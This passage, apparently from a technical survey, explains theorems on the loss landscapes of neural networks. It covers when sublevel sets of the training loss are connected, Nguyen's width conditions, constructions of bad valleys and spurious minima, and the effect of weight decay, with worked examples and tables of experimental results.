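These one-sided inverses, called pseudo-inverses, vary continuously as long as the matrices keep full rank, so W₁ changes continuously with G, W₂ and W₃.

A small example has one training sample with input 1, two hidden neurons, one output, and leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side. If the output weights are (3, 4), their pseudo-inverse is (3/25, 4/25). Multiplying the pseudo-inverse by a desired output of 5 gives the features (0.6, 0.8), and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For an output of −5, the features are (−0.6, −0.8), which leaky ReLU produces from the incoming weights −6 and −8. This calculation fails for ordinary ReLU, which cannot produce negative features.

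### Joining two networks

Let P and Q be two parameter settings with loss at most α. The proof first gives every weight matrix above the first layer full rank without changing the loss. If W₂ lacks full rank, some first-layer neuron has outgoing weights that are a linear combination of other neurons' outgoing weights. Suppose neuron 3's outgoing weights are twice neuron 1's minus neuron 2's. We can gradually add twice neuron 3's features to neuron 1's and subtract neuron 3's features from neuron 2's, while shrinking neuron 3's features to zero at the same rate. This keeps the product F₁W₂ constant. It is the move for redundant neurons from the previous section with the roles of features and outgoing weights exchanged, and it works because the first layer can produce any features on independent inputs. Neuron 3 now outputs zero on every sample, so its outgoing weights can take any values,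 including ones that raise the rank of W₂. The proof repeats this procedure for W₃ and the matrices above it, using the backward calculation to control the features of the layer below.

P's first layer may still differ from the one that the backward calculation gives for P's outputs. But with the upper layers fixed at full rank, all the first-layer weights that produce a given output form a connected set, because each step backwards adds only the solutions of a linear equation. The first layer can therefore move continuously to the calculated solution without changing the loss.

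Next, the proof moves each of P's upper matrices to its counterpart in Q along a path that keeps it at full rank. Such a path exists because the narrowing widths, used here again, make these matrices non-square, and Evard and Jafari proved in 1994 that the full-rank matrices of any given non-square shape form a connected set. For example, a non-zero pair of numbers can reach its negative by going around the origin, but a single non-zero number, which is a full-rank one-by-one matrix, would have to pass through zero. While the upper matrices move, the backward calculation keeps updating W₁ so that the outputs stay fixed.

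The two-neuron example shows the compensation at work. Its output stays at 5 while its output weights turn from (3, 4) to (−3, −4).

| Output weights | Features that give output 5 | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−4, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−8, 0.6) |
| (−3, −4) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−6, −8) |

P and Q now differ only in the first layer. We choose a matrix of outputs Ĝ whose loss φ(Ĝ) is no higher than that of either network, and move P's outputs in a straight line to Ĝ, again by recalculating W₁. Since φ is convex, the loss along this path never exceeds its starting value. We then do the same with Q. The calculation gives the same W₁ whenever the upper layers and the outputs are the same, so both paths end at the same parameters, and together they connect P to Q inside the sublevel set.

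The construction also shows that every connected piece of every level set is unbounded. We can multiply W₂ by an ever larger factor and adjust the first layer to keep the loss constant, which gives a path along which the weights grow without limit. For leaky ReLU, this already follows from rescaling a neuron, but Nguyen's argument also covers activation functions without that symmetry.

On its own, the theorem applies only to training sets with no more examples than input dimensions, because it requires the inputs to be linearly independent. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a network that takes the raw pixels as input can meet the condition with at most 784 of the 60,000 training images.

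### A wide layer supplies the independent data

Nguyen allows arbitrary distinct inputs but restricts the network's layer widths. If some hidden layer k has at least N neurons and the layers above it narrow strictly towards the output, the loss has no bad valleys. The layers below k can have any width.

This also requires that the activation function not equal a linear combination of shifted copies of itself. A straight line fails this condition because x = 2(x − 1) − (x − 2), and the exponential fails because eˣ = e · eˣ⁻¹. ReLU and leaky ReLU meet it because each has a single kink, at zero, whereas a combination of copies shifted by non-zero amounts has its kinks elsewhere.

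The proof starts at a typical point inside an arbitrary valley. There, different samples still have different features just below layer k, and each neuron in layer k receives a different total input for each sample. If the features of layer k span fewer than N dimensions, at least one neuron is redundant, and we can make it inactive without changing the loss.

Changing that neuron's bias is then enough to find a new feature. Let its total inputs on the N samples be u₁, …, u_N, all different. With an added bias b, its feature is the list σ(u₁ + b), …, σ(u_N + b). If these lists stayed within a space of fewer than N dimensions for all b, one fixed nontrivial linear combination of their entries would be zero for every b. Rearranging this equation would express σ through shifted copies of itself, which the condition forbids. So some value of b gives a feature outside the space that the layer's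 features currently span, and the neuron's bias can shift by that amount without changing the loss. Repeating this raises the rank to N.

At that point the features of layer k are N linearly independent rows, which can serve as training inputs for the layers above. The basic theorem applies to those upper layers, and a path inside the valley leads to a loss as close to the lowest value as we like.

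This argument works on one network at a time. To connect two networks, the proof must also make their wide layers agree, along with any layers below. Nguyen therefore requires the first layer to be the wide one, with 2N neurons. At that width, the neuron exchange from the one-hidden-layer proof also works here, because the upper layers depend on the first only through the product F₁W₂, which the exchange keeps constant. Once the first layers agree, their shared features serve as independent training inputs for the layers above. So with a first layer of width 2N and strictly narrowing layers after it, every sublevel set is connected.

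### One spare neuron is enough

The 2019 theorems left a gap between widths N and 2N. Nguyen closed it in the 2021 note with a proof that needs a first layer of width only N + 1 and keeps the other conditions unchanged. The proof matches the first layers one neuron at a time instead of moving N neurons at once.

We keep Q fixed, number the neurons so that the first N of Q's features are independent, and suppose that P's first k − 1 neurons match Q's. There are more neurons than dimensions, so some neuron of P has a feature that depends linearly on those of the neurons before it. If the first k − 1 features are independent, this neuron is at position k or later. If k − 1 ≥ N, neuron k's feature depends on those of the first N neurons. In either case, a redundant neuron exists at position k or later. We make it inactive, give it neuron k's incoming weights, and transfer neuron k's output weight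 to it. Neuron k is now inactive, so we can change its incoming weights to those it has in Q.

The table shows this procedure for two training samples and three neurons. P's features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and Q's are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), so the first two neurons have to swap places. In every row, the network outputs 3 and 4 on the two samples.

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output weights |
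|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 3, 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 take over neuron 3's weight | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3, 4, 0 |
| Neuron 3 moves to neuron 1's feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3, 4, 0 |
| Neuron 3 takes over neuron 1's weight | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 4, 3 |
| Neuron 1 moves to its place in Q | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 4, 3 |
| Neuron 1 takes over neuron 2's weight | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 4, 0, 3 |
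| Neuron 2 moves to its place in Q | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4, 0, 3 |
| Neuron 2 takes over neuron 3's weight | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4, 3, 0 |
| Neuron 3 moves to its place in Q | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 4, 3, 0 |

One spare neuron is enough to rearrange the first layer of one network to match the other's. At width N there may be no spare neuron, and the sublevel sets can be disconnected. The proof uses the deeper layers only after the first layers match, when the basic theorem connects the remaining layers of the two networks.

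Four years later, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) still cited width N + 1 as the result for deep networks.

### ReLU and the width of the other layers

The backward calculation is not available for ordinary ReLU, so Nguyen's 2019 paper gives a separate theorem for it. This theorem requires every hidden layer to be wide, but the layers no longer need to narrow. If each hidden layer has at least N neurons, there are no bad valleys, and if each has at least 2N, every sublevel set is connected.

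For deep networks, the proof starts with the first layer and makes its features independent while keeping the loss constant. This also keeps the samples distinct. The proof then uses these features as inputs to the second layer and repeats the process up to the last hidden layer. Only the output weights then remain, and a straight line completes the path. With leaky ReLU, one wide layer is enough because the proof can use the inverse activation to handle all the layers above it. For four hidden layers and 60,000 samples, the ReLU theorem requires at least 480,000 neurons to guarantee connectedness, while the leaky-ReLU theorem of the same year requires 120,000 in the first layer and the other layers can be small.

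The 2021 note states its result only for invertible activations, but its neuron-by-neuron matching never uses the inverse. We can therefore use it in place of the older matching in each layer of the ReLU proof, which shows that N + 1 neurons in every hidden layer are enough for ReLU too.

Nguyen suggests that leaky ReLU might generally give an easier loss surface than ReLU. The theorems only weakly support this, since they differ in what their proofs require and do not show that a ReLU network with one wide layer has disconnected sublevel sets. In the one-neuron example the reverse was true, with sublevel sets connected for ReLU and disconnected for leaky ReLU.

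### Connections straight to the output

An earlier theorem does not require a wide layer. Nguyen and colleagues (2018) show that the loss has no bad valleys if at least N hidden neurons, from any mixture of layers, connect directly to the output through their own weights. If the last hidden layer has fewer than N neurons, this condition can be met by adding connections to the output from neurons in earlier layers. The rest of the network can have almost any shape without loops, and groups of neurons in a layer may share incoming weights, as in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. The paper does not show that the loss has connected sublevel sets.

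The proof shows that the N features are already linearly independent for almost every choice of hidden weights, without moving inactive neurons. It first constructs one such choice. With the samples sorted and suitable biases, neuron j gives a fixed non-zero value on sample j and a value near zero on all later samples. These near-zero values tend to zero as the incoming weights grow, because the activation functions considered, such as the sigmoid, vanish at minus infinity. A triangular matrix with non-zero diagonal entries has a non-zero determinant, so the features are independent for large enough weights.

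The activations must also be real analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every point. The determinant is then an analytic function of the weights, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of zero volume. Every valley has positive volume and so contains a point with independent features. From there, the output weights can move in a straight line to a loss as low as we like. The argument does not work for ReLU, which is not analytic. A dead ReLU neuron stays dead throughout a region of weights, so dependent features can fill a positive volume. Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, is allowed under an extra condition on how the connected neurons depend on each other.

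The same paper tested whether such networks are useful on new data. The researchers took standard convolutional networks and connected a random subset of N hidden neurons to the output. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from small batches of samples, and used no regularisation. The main data set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they also trained only the output weights and left the hidden weights at random values, as the proof suggests. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks trained without artificially varied images.

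| Network | Sigmoid, original | Sigmoid, added connections | Softplus, original | Softplus, added connections | Softplus, random hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| VGG13 | 10.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 61.4 |
| VGG16 | 10.0 | 70.6 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 61.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 86.4 | 81.5 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 55.4 |

Every network in the table reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set except the original VGG networks with sigmoid activations, which did no better than guessing. The last two columns show that fully trained networks did 16 to 31 percentage points better on new images than random-weight networks, although both fit all the training images. The path in the proof leads to the same kind of solution as the random-weight networks. A theorem about the training loss can't distinguish these networks from the better ones or explain why SGD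 finds the better ones.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment does not show whether the added connections made the sigmoid networks trainable by removing bad valleys or by giving the gradient a short path from the output to the lower layers. The researchers relate the improvement directly to the absence of bad valleys, which is possible. The original sigmoid networks converged to a constant output as the signal from the last hidden layer faded, a known problem of deep sigmoid networks that the researchers could not explain theoretically. DenseNet121 trained well with sigmoids even without added connections to its output, and they attribute this to its existing connections between hidden layers, which help gradients flow. All the original softplus networks fitted the training set without the added connections, so their trainability did not depend on those connections.

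The theorem does not strictly cover the VGG networks in the table because their max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch, are not analytic. It does apply when convolutional layers replace the pooling, and the results then followed much the same pattern. The added connections raised the softplus networks' test accuracy by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, to around 76 per cent, while random hidden weights gave 53 to 56 per cent.

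A smaller test used a narrow network, with 150 fully connected layers of ten softplus neurons each, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 1,000 of its 1,500 hidden neurons connected directly to the output, SGD reached zero training error within 200 passes through the data. Without those added connections, the network failed to converge in 1,000 passes, although the researchers chose the best of four step sizes for each network.

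### What the widths amount to

For the full MNIST training set, N + 1 is 60,001. With 784 pixels per image and a bias for each neuron, a first layer of that width has about 47 million parameters, although far smaller networks classify MNIST images well. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many image-recognition benchmarks, has about 1.28 million training images in its usual version. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a fully connected first layer of width N + 1 would have roughly 193 billion weights.

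Varying the training images makes the requirement harder to meet, because each distinct version counts as a sample. In further CIFAR-10 runs, Nguyen and colleagues shifted each image by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, and sometimes mirrored it. The 81 positions and two orientations give up to 162 versions of each image. If the training loss averages over all of them, N can reach 8.1 million.

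The leaky-ReLU theorem also requires the layers after the first to become strictly narrower, so it does not cover networks with two equally wide consecutive layers after the first. The last hidden layer must be wider than the output, which means at least 1,001 neurons for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The theorem on direct connections avoids these conditions, but connecting 1.28 million neurons to 1,000 outputs adds 1.28 billion weights.

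Some convolutional networks have layers this large, but their neurons share weights, so the moves used in the proofs for fully connected layers do not carry over. Li and colleagues point out that the widest layers of VGG and Inception, two convolutional networks for ImageNet, have about 3 million and 1.3 million neurons, compared with around 1.2 million training samples by their count. This counts a neuron for every position in the image, although the same filters are used at each position. The network that Nguyen and colleagues used for MNIST has 50,176 neurons in its first layer but only 64 filters, each with nine weights and a bias, for a total of 640 parameters. Giving one inactive neuron in that layer new incoming weights would change 783 others at the same time.

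*Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017) supplies part of what a convolutional version would need. It proves that weights exist for which a convolutional layer with at least N neurons, counted over all positions, produces linearly independent features, even with ReLU and max-pooling. Proving that sublevel sets are connected would also require constant-loss paths to such weights from every starting point, and a way to match two networks filter by filter. Nguyen's 2019 paper says that its theorems do not directly apply to convolutional networks and offers them as a step towards that case.

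### Residual networks and transformers

No theorem in the 2025 and 2026 literature appears to extend connected sublevel sets to convolutional networks, residual networks or transformers. A residual network adds a layer's input to its output, so both normally need the same width, which conflicts with the narrowing condition. The backward calculation would also have to invert this sum instead of the activation function alone. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have the same additions. They also have attention layers, which combine features from different positions in a text using weights that depend on those features.

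Recent work in this direction either proves a different kind of result or offers only a conjecture. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to match a fixed "teacher" network on Gaussian inputs. They construct a teacher with three neurons for which bad local minima of the population loss persist however wide the learning network becomes. Adding a trainable linear connection from input to output removes them. More generally, the connection removes all bad minima with non-negative output weights if the learner is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors lie in one plane. This is evidence that changing the architecture can remove bad minima that extra width cannot. However, the result concerns local minima, which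 can exist even when every sublevel set is connected, as in the example of the single ReLU neuron.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) conjectures that, for a network that learns addition modulo 97, the sublevel set of all parameter settings with loss up to 0.0015 is connected. The supporting evidence is a path, found numerically, between two separately trained networks, along which the loss stays below that value.

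The other open question, which Nguyen asked in 2019, is whether adding layers could remove bad valleys or connect the sublevel sets if every layer stays much narrower than N. Depth does not strengthen any of the theorems above, and the extra layers make them harder to prove.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* comes closest to a positive answer, but for a different kind of model. Its tree tensor networks arrange the computation as a tree, and each node applies a map that is linear in each of its inputs separately. Non-increasing paths to lower loss exist for every target that the tree can represent exactly, and the result has no width requirement tied to the number of samples. This guarantee, which the paper describes as an absence of bad valleys, is weaker than a guarantee of a path to the lowest loss, as the outer valleys of g(x) in the first section show.

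## Proofs that sublevel sets can be disconnected

A first hidden layer of N + 1 neurons is enough to make every sublevel set connected if the other conditions of Nguyen's theorem hold. With only N neurons, the set of parameters that fit the training data perfectly can be disconnected. Nguyen proves this for networks with one hidden layer, using the fact that reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged.

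### Swapping two neurons

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and two outputs, and the training set has two samples. The target is (1, 0) for the first sample and (0, 1) for the second, so the matrix of targets is the identity. The network's outputs are FW, where F is the 2 × 2 matrix of features and W holds the output weights. A perfect fit requires FW to equal the identity, so F must be invertible.

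Swapping the two neurons of a perfect fit, together with their output weights, leaves FW unchanged but swaps the columns of F, which reverses the sign of its determinant. The determinant varies continuously along any path from the original network to the swapped one, so it must be zero somewhere. At that point F is not invertible and the fit cannot be perfect.

Nguyen's theorem covers any width n from 2 to N. It assumes that the network can fit the data perfectly and that some n training samples have linearly independent targets. The n × n block of F for those samples is then invertible in every perfect fit. Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of the block's determinant, so the perfect fits form at least two disconnected pieces.

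With squared error, this example has a barrier between its global minima, unlike the earlier example whose set of global minima was also disconnected. The theorem alone does not establish this barrier because it covers only perfect fits. When the determinant is zero, the output matrix has rank at most one, so its total squared error from the 2 × 2 identity is at least 1. Averaged over the two samples, the loss is at least 1/2, so every sublevel set below 1/2 is also disconnected.

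### Networks with few outputs

A network with m outputs can have at most m linearly independent targets, so Nguyen's condition requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, which means at least N outputs at width N. For a classifier with ten outputs, the argument covers at most ten hidden neurons, however many training images there are. It does not apply to networks with a single output. The note therefore shows that N + 1 is the best width condition that holds for every number of outputs, but a smaller width may be enough when there are few outputs.

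Nguyen's basic theorem shows that if the training inputs are linearly independent and a leaky-ReLU network's hidden layer is wider than its output, every sublevel set of the training loss is connected. Two hidden neurons are then enough for a network with one output, whatever the value of N.

But a network with one output can still have disconnected sublevel sets at width N. Suppose two ReLU neurons without biases must fit the inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1. A neuron with a positive weight responds only to the input 1, and a neuron with a negative weight responds only to −1, so a perfect fit needs one of each. To exchange their roles, the first neuron's weight has to cross zero. When it does, the other neuron can fit only one of the samples, so the loss is at least 1/2. Biases would remove this obstacle, because a single neuron with weight 0 and bias 1 fits both samples.

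Freeman and Bruna tested a network with two outputs and three ReLU neurons without biases, whose task was to map each of three points in the plane to the next. A numerical search failed to find a low-loss path from a trained network to a copy with two neurons swapped. This does not prove that no path exists, and Nguyen's theorem does not apply because, with two outputs, at most two targets can be independent. The determinant argument does not settle whether N neurons can be too few when the network has biases, several samples and fewer outputs than neurons.

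### Two clusters and permuted neurons

Freeman and Bruna had already used swapped neurons in 2016 to show that the population loss can have disconnected sublevel sets. In their example, the inputs come from two Gaussian clusters in the plane and the network has two ReLU neurons. One solution separates the clusters, and the other is the same solution with the neurons swapped. They state that both solutions have a loss close to zero when the clusters are tight, and that every path between the two solutions passes through a first-layer weight matrix of rank one, where the loss is at least 1/2.

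The example needs repair. Its target is the input's deviation from the center of its cluster, with a sign that depends on the cluster. This target shrinks to zero along with the clusters, so a network that always outputs zero also has a loss near zero, and the loss stays low along a path through that network. A weight matrix of rank one isn't necessarily an obstacle either, because ReLU neurons with the opposite weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) still give different outputs for the points (1, 0) and (0, 1).

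The bound of 1/2 does hold if the two clusters are equally likely and centered at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is the center of the input's cluster. Averaging each neuron's feature over each cluster gives a 2 × 2 matrix, and swapping the neurons reverses the sign of its determinant. The determinant is therefore zero somewhere on the path, and at that point the average outputs for the two clusters form a matrix of rank at most one. Because the target is constant within each cluster, the expected squared error in a cluster is at least the squared error of its average output, so the loss at that point is at least 1/2.

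The same calculation applies to a network with ten equally common classes, ten outputs and ten neurons in the last hidden layer. Suppose the loss is squared error, with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If two copies of a good network differ only in that two neurons in that layer are swapped, every continuous path between them reaches a loss of at least 0.1. An eleventh neuron would remove this obstacle because the matrix of average features would no longer be square.

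Freeman and Bruna also argue that sublevel sets can be disconnected for ReLU networks of any architecture. They draw the inputs from a distribution that covers the whole input space, such as a Gaussian, and use the network's outputs at some parameters θ as the targets. Then θ and every copy of it with permuted neurons have zero loss. A ReLU network divides its input space into cells and is linear on each. They argue that a path from θ to a permuted copy must change this division and therefore the function, which makes the loss positive.

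With one hidden layer, the kinks in the network's output show why. Each neuron creates a kink where its total input is zero. While the loss is zero, the kinks have to stay where they are, so two neurons cannot exchange positions. This argument requires a θ in which every neuron contributes its own kink, because an inactive neuron could take over another neuron's role and leave the other neuron free to move, as in the earlier path between two leaky-ReLU solutions. The argument gives no lower bound on the barrier.

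To get from disconnected sets to bad minima, Freeman and Bruna propose mixing two such target networks, θ and θ′, by choosing at random which one supplies the target. This can give θ and θ′ different losses, and they conjecture that both remain local minima. For squared error, the original points generally do not remain minima, because the best prediction is now a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, and a small change in the output weights at θ will usually move the output closer to that average. There may still be a minimum nearby.

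### Bad valleys at any width

Permuted copies of a perfect fit can lie in separate pieces of a sublevel set, but Venturi and colleagues prove that some pieces can contain no perfect fit. Their theorem covers one-hidden-layer networks with at least two inputs, squared error, and ReLU, softplus or sigmoid activations. For any width and any number M, some data distribution produces a bad valley whose lowest loss is at least M above the global minimum. From part of this valley, every path to a global minimum must rise to at least M above the valley's lowest loss.

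The idea works even for a single ReLU neuron without a bias. Suppose the input is (1, 0) with target 1 half of the time, and (0, 1) with target −2 the other half. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the neuron's two outputs cannot have opposite signs.

| Output weight | Best outputs for the two inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 2.5 |
| Negative | 0 and −2 | 0.5 |

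A network with a positive output weight can lower its loss to 2. To reach the global minimum of 0.5, its output weight has to pass through zero, where the loss is 2.5.

For a network with n neurons, Venturi and colleagues choose a target with two parts that depend on different input coordinates. The first part is a sum of n neurons with positive output weights that no n − 1 such neurons can approximate closely. The second part is a large negative multiple of one more neuron. Matching both parts takes n + 1 neurons, one more than the network has. If all its output weights are positive, the network can match the first part but not the second. With one negative output weight, it can match the second part and most of the first, which gives a lower loss. Any continuous path from the first arrangement to the second passes through a point where some output weight is zero, and the remaining positive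 neurons then fit neither part.

Scaling up the targets can make the climb as high as we like, so a large M partly reflects the units. For example, multiplying every target by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100. The loss never has to rise above the larger of its starting value and the loss of always outputting zero, because the network can shrink its output weights to zero before moving its hidden weights. In the one-neuron example, the loss climbs from 2 to 2.5, and this increase is a fifth of the loss of always outputting zero.

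The bad valley has positive volume, so if the starting weights come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, there is some chance of starting inside it. The theorem does not quantify that chance. It also requires an activation function that is never negative, which excludes leaky ReLU.

For the activation z², the theorem proves the existence of bad valleys only for small widths. With d inputs, some distribution produces them at any width up to d − 1, but at width 2d + 1 no distribution does. For 10 inputs, this leaves widths 10 to 20 undecided.

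### Why width N still rules them out

The positive theorem says that, for a fixed set of N samples, a network with at least N neurons has no bad valleys. The negative theorem says that, for a fixed width, there is a distribution that creates a bad valley, and this distribution can have more points than the network has neurons. It does not give a single distribution that is bad at every width. In the one-neuron example, two points create the bad valley, and adding a second neuron removes it.

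Suppose we choose such a distribution for a network with 1,000 neurons, then train the network on 1,000 samples from it. The training loss has no bad valleys, but the population loss has one. The path out of that valley in the training loss can end at a network that fits the 1,000 samples and is wrong almost everywhere else. With more samples and the same width, the training loss can have bad valleys too. Sharifnassab and colleagues show this for ReLU networks with their lower bound.

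### Random starting points

The distributions above are deliberately difficult. Venturi and colleagues also study increasingly wide networks on a fixed distribution. For networks with one output and activations such as ReLU, they draw each neuron's incoming weights and bias at random from a sphere. With high probability, there is then a path from the starting point, along which the loss never increases, to a loss within λ of the lowest that any function of the inputs could achieve. The required width is proportional to 1/λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For sufficiently regular targets, ten times as many neurons therefore bring the guaranteed loss almost ten times closer to that lowest value.

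The path changes only the output weights, because a linear combination of enough random features already approximates the target. Bad valleys may still exist, but from most random starting points they can block descent only when the loss is near its minimum.

The probability in this result is over the random hidden weights, although the paper describes it as a result about typical data. The data can follow almost any distribution, but the width needed for a useful guarantee depends on that distribution. The guarantee also applies only to the starting point. Once training has changed the hidden weights, they are no longer random, and the theorem does not rule out that they have moved into a worse region.

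### How common bad minima are

Bad valleys also occur with data not designed to produce them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained small networks to match a "teacher" network on Gaussian inputs. Both networks add up the outputs of their ReLU neurons, with every output weight fixed at 1, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. The loss is the population loss, which has an exact formula. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 random starts from which gradient descent ended at a bad local minimum.

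| Neurons in the trained network | Teacher of the same size | Teacher with one neuron fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6 | 0 |
| 12 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 85.1 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 49.1 |

In networks of up to 20 neurons, no run ended at a bad minimum when the network had at least two more neurons than the teacher. Safran and Shamir also prove that, when there are many inputs, bad minima exist for nearly all teachers of these sizes with random weight vectors.

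Gradient descent stops near a minimum, so the researchers had to prove that a minimum was actually there. They bounded the slope and curvature at each stopping point using arithmetic with guaranteed precision. The bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. They also imply that each of these minima lies in a bad valley, because a path that stays below the lowest loss on the sphere cannot cross it. The spheres are tiny, so the proof establishes little about how deep the valleys are.

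Training the output weights as well would not remove these valleys. As long as an output weight v is positive, vσ(w·x) equals σ(vw·x), so the loss depends only on the products vw. None of these products can reach zero inside the valley, so no output weight can change sign there.

*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) partly explains why a few extra neurons help. It proves that adding two neurons turns several infinite families of symmetric bad minima into saddles, and that one neuron is enough for one of these families. But extra neurons do not always help, as the three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues shows.

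In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) examine what happens to a bad minimum when a network with smooth activations gets wider. They replace one neuron with several copies that have the same incoming weights and split its output weight. For example, an output weight of 3 can become 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. Every split is a stationary point with the same loss, so together they form a plateau. If the original point was a non-degenerate local minimum, the plateau contains either only saddles or both saddles and local minima.

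These results about local minima and saddles also have a consequence for valleys. From a minimum on a mixed plateau, the output weight can be shifted among the copies without changing the loss until the network reaches a saddle, where the loss can decrease. The old minimum is then no longer the lowest point of its valley, although the new lowest point may still be above the global minimum. Ding and colleagues say it is still unclear how bad local minima coexist with the favorable global structure of wide networks.

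For almost every data set, the loss has bad local minima that are not the bottom of a bad valley. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) proves this for single-output networks of any depth with at least two neurons in each hidden layer. The activation function must have a straight, non-constant segment but not be a polynomial, a condition that ReLU and leaky ReLU meet. Under these conditions, there is a continuum of non-global local minima for every target that is not an affine function of the inputs (a linear function plus a constant). The theorem covers the training loss and, for bounded inputs, the population loss.

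The construction of these minima uses biases that keep every neuron on the straight segment of its activation function for all inputs. The network and all networks with nearby parameters then compute affine functions, so if the network computes the best affine fit, no nearby network has a lower loss. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, the best affine fit is the constant 2/3, with a loss of 2/9. Two ReLU neurons can fit these samples exactly by computing |x|. This two-neuron network has seven parameters, and its minima with loss 2/9 include a set of dimension at least five.

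Christof and Kowalczyk show that some network always achieves a lower loss than the best affine fit. They let one neuron in each layer compute that fit and use the others to add a small multiple of another function. If no addition lowered the loss, its slope would be zero in the direction of every function those neurons can compute. Sums of such functions can approximate any continuous function, so the slope would be zero in every direction. For the loss functions in the theorem, that happens only at a perfect fit, which an affine function cannot achieve here.

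These minima persist in networks wide enough for every sublevel set to be connected. For the three samples above, four leaky-ReLU neurons are enough by Nguyen's theorem, but the network still has the minima with loss 2/9. The path out of such a minimum first makes one neuron inactive and moves its kink to a point between the inputs, and the loss starts to fall only after that.

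## How weight decay changes the picture

The theorems so far concern the training loss alone, but practitioners usually train with weight decay, which discourages large parameters. In its simplest form it adds a penalty on the squared parameters, so that training minimises

Φ(θ) + (β/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared parameters and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Each step of gradient descent then also multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below 1. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, note that the penalty and the shrinking are equivalent for gradient descent but not for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. Below, the penalised loss is the sum above, and an optimal network is one that minimises it.

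### Moves that now have a price

The earlier proofs rely on weight changes that leave the network's output unchanged, but with weight decay these changes can raise the penalised loss. Giving an inactive neuron larger incoming weights increases the penalty, and transferring a redundant neuron's contribution to other neurons can also increase it. Rescaling a ReLU neuron still leaves the unpenalised loss unchanged, but the penalty is smallest at a single scale, where the output weight v and the incoming weight vector w satisfy |v| = ‖w‖. In an optimal ReLU network with one hidden layer, every neuron is balanced in this way, and every inactive neuron has all its weights at zero.

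Take one ReLU neuron, one training sample with input 1 and target 1, and β = 0.72. The penalised loss,

(v·max(w, 0) − 1)² + 0.36(v² + w²),

has a single global minimum of about 0.59 at v = w = 0.8. The half-plane of bad minima at negative w is gone, because the penalty now slopes towards the origin there. Gradient descent from that half-plane still fails, however. Each small step multiplies v and w by the same factor, so they head straight for the origin and w never becomes positive. The origin is not a local minimum, since small equal positive values of v and w give a lower penalised loss, but the gradient there is zero.

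The penalty also bounds the sublevel sets. If the training loss is never negative, any θ with penalised loss at most α satisfies ‖θ‖² ≤ 2α/β. A global minimum therefore exists even with cross-entropy, and because no valley extends to infinity, every bad valley contains a bad local minimum.

If the optimal networks form separate pieces, the barrier between the pieces is always positive, because the penalised loss has a minimum on any closed, bounded surface that separates one piece from the others, and that minimum is above the optimal value. The sublevel sets just above the optimal value are therefore disconnected too. However, a connected optimal set does not rule out bad valleys at higher levels.

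### Linear networks

For a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, Freeman and Bruna extend their connectedness result to the penalised loss. They prove that every sublevel set is connected if the hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and output dimensions.

If the neuron in the last example is linear instead of ReLU, there are two optimal networks, v = w = 0.8 and v = w = −0.8. With two hidden linear neurons, the optimal networks are those in which each neuron's output weight equals its incoming weight and v₁² + v₂² = 0.64. These networks form a circle of radius 0.8, and half of that circle connects (v₁, v₂) = (0.8, 0) to (−0.8, 0).

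One hidden layer is a favourable case because the lowest penalty for a given product of two weight matrices is β times the sum of the product's singular values, which is a convex function of the product. With more layers, the lowest penalty is not convex. For three scalar weights with product p, for example, it is (3β/2)|p|^(2/3), which rises steeply from zero and then more slowly.

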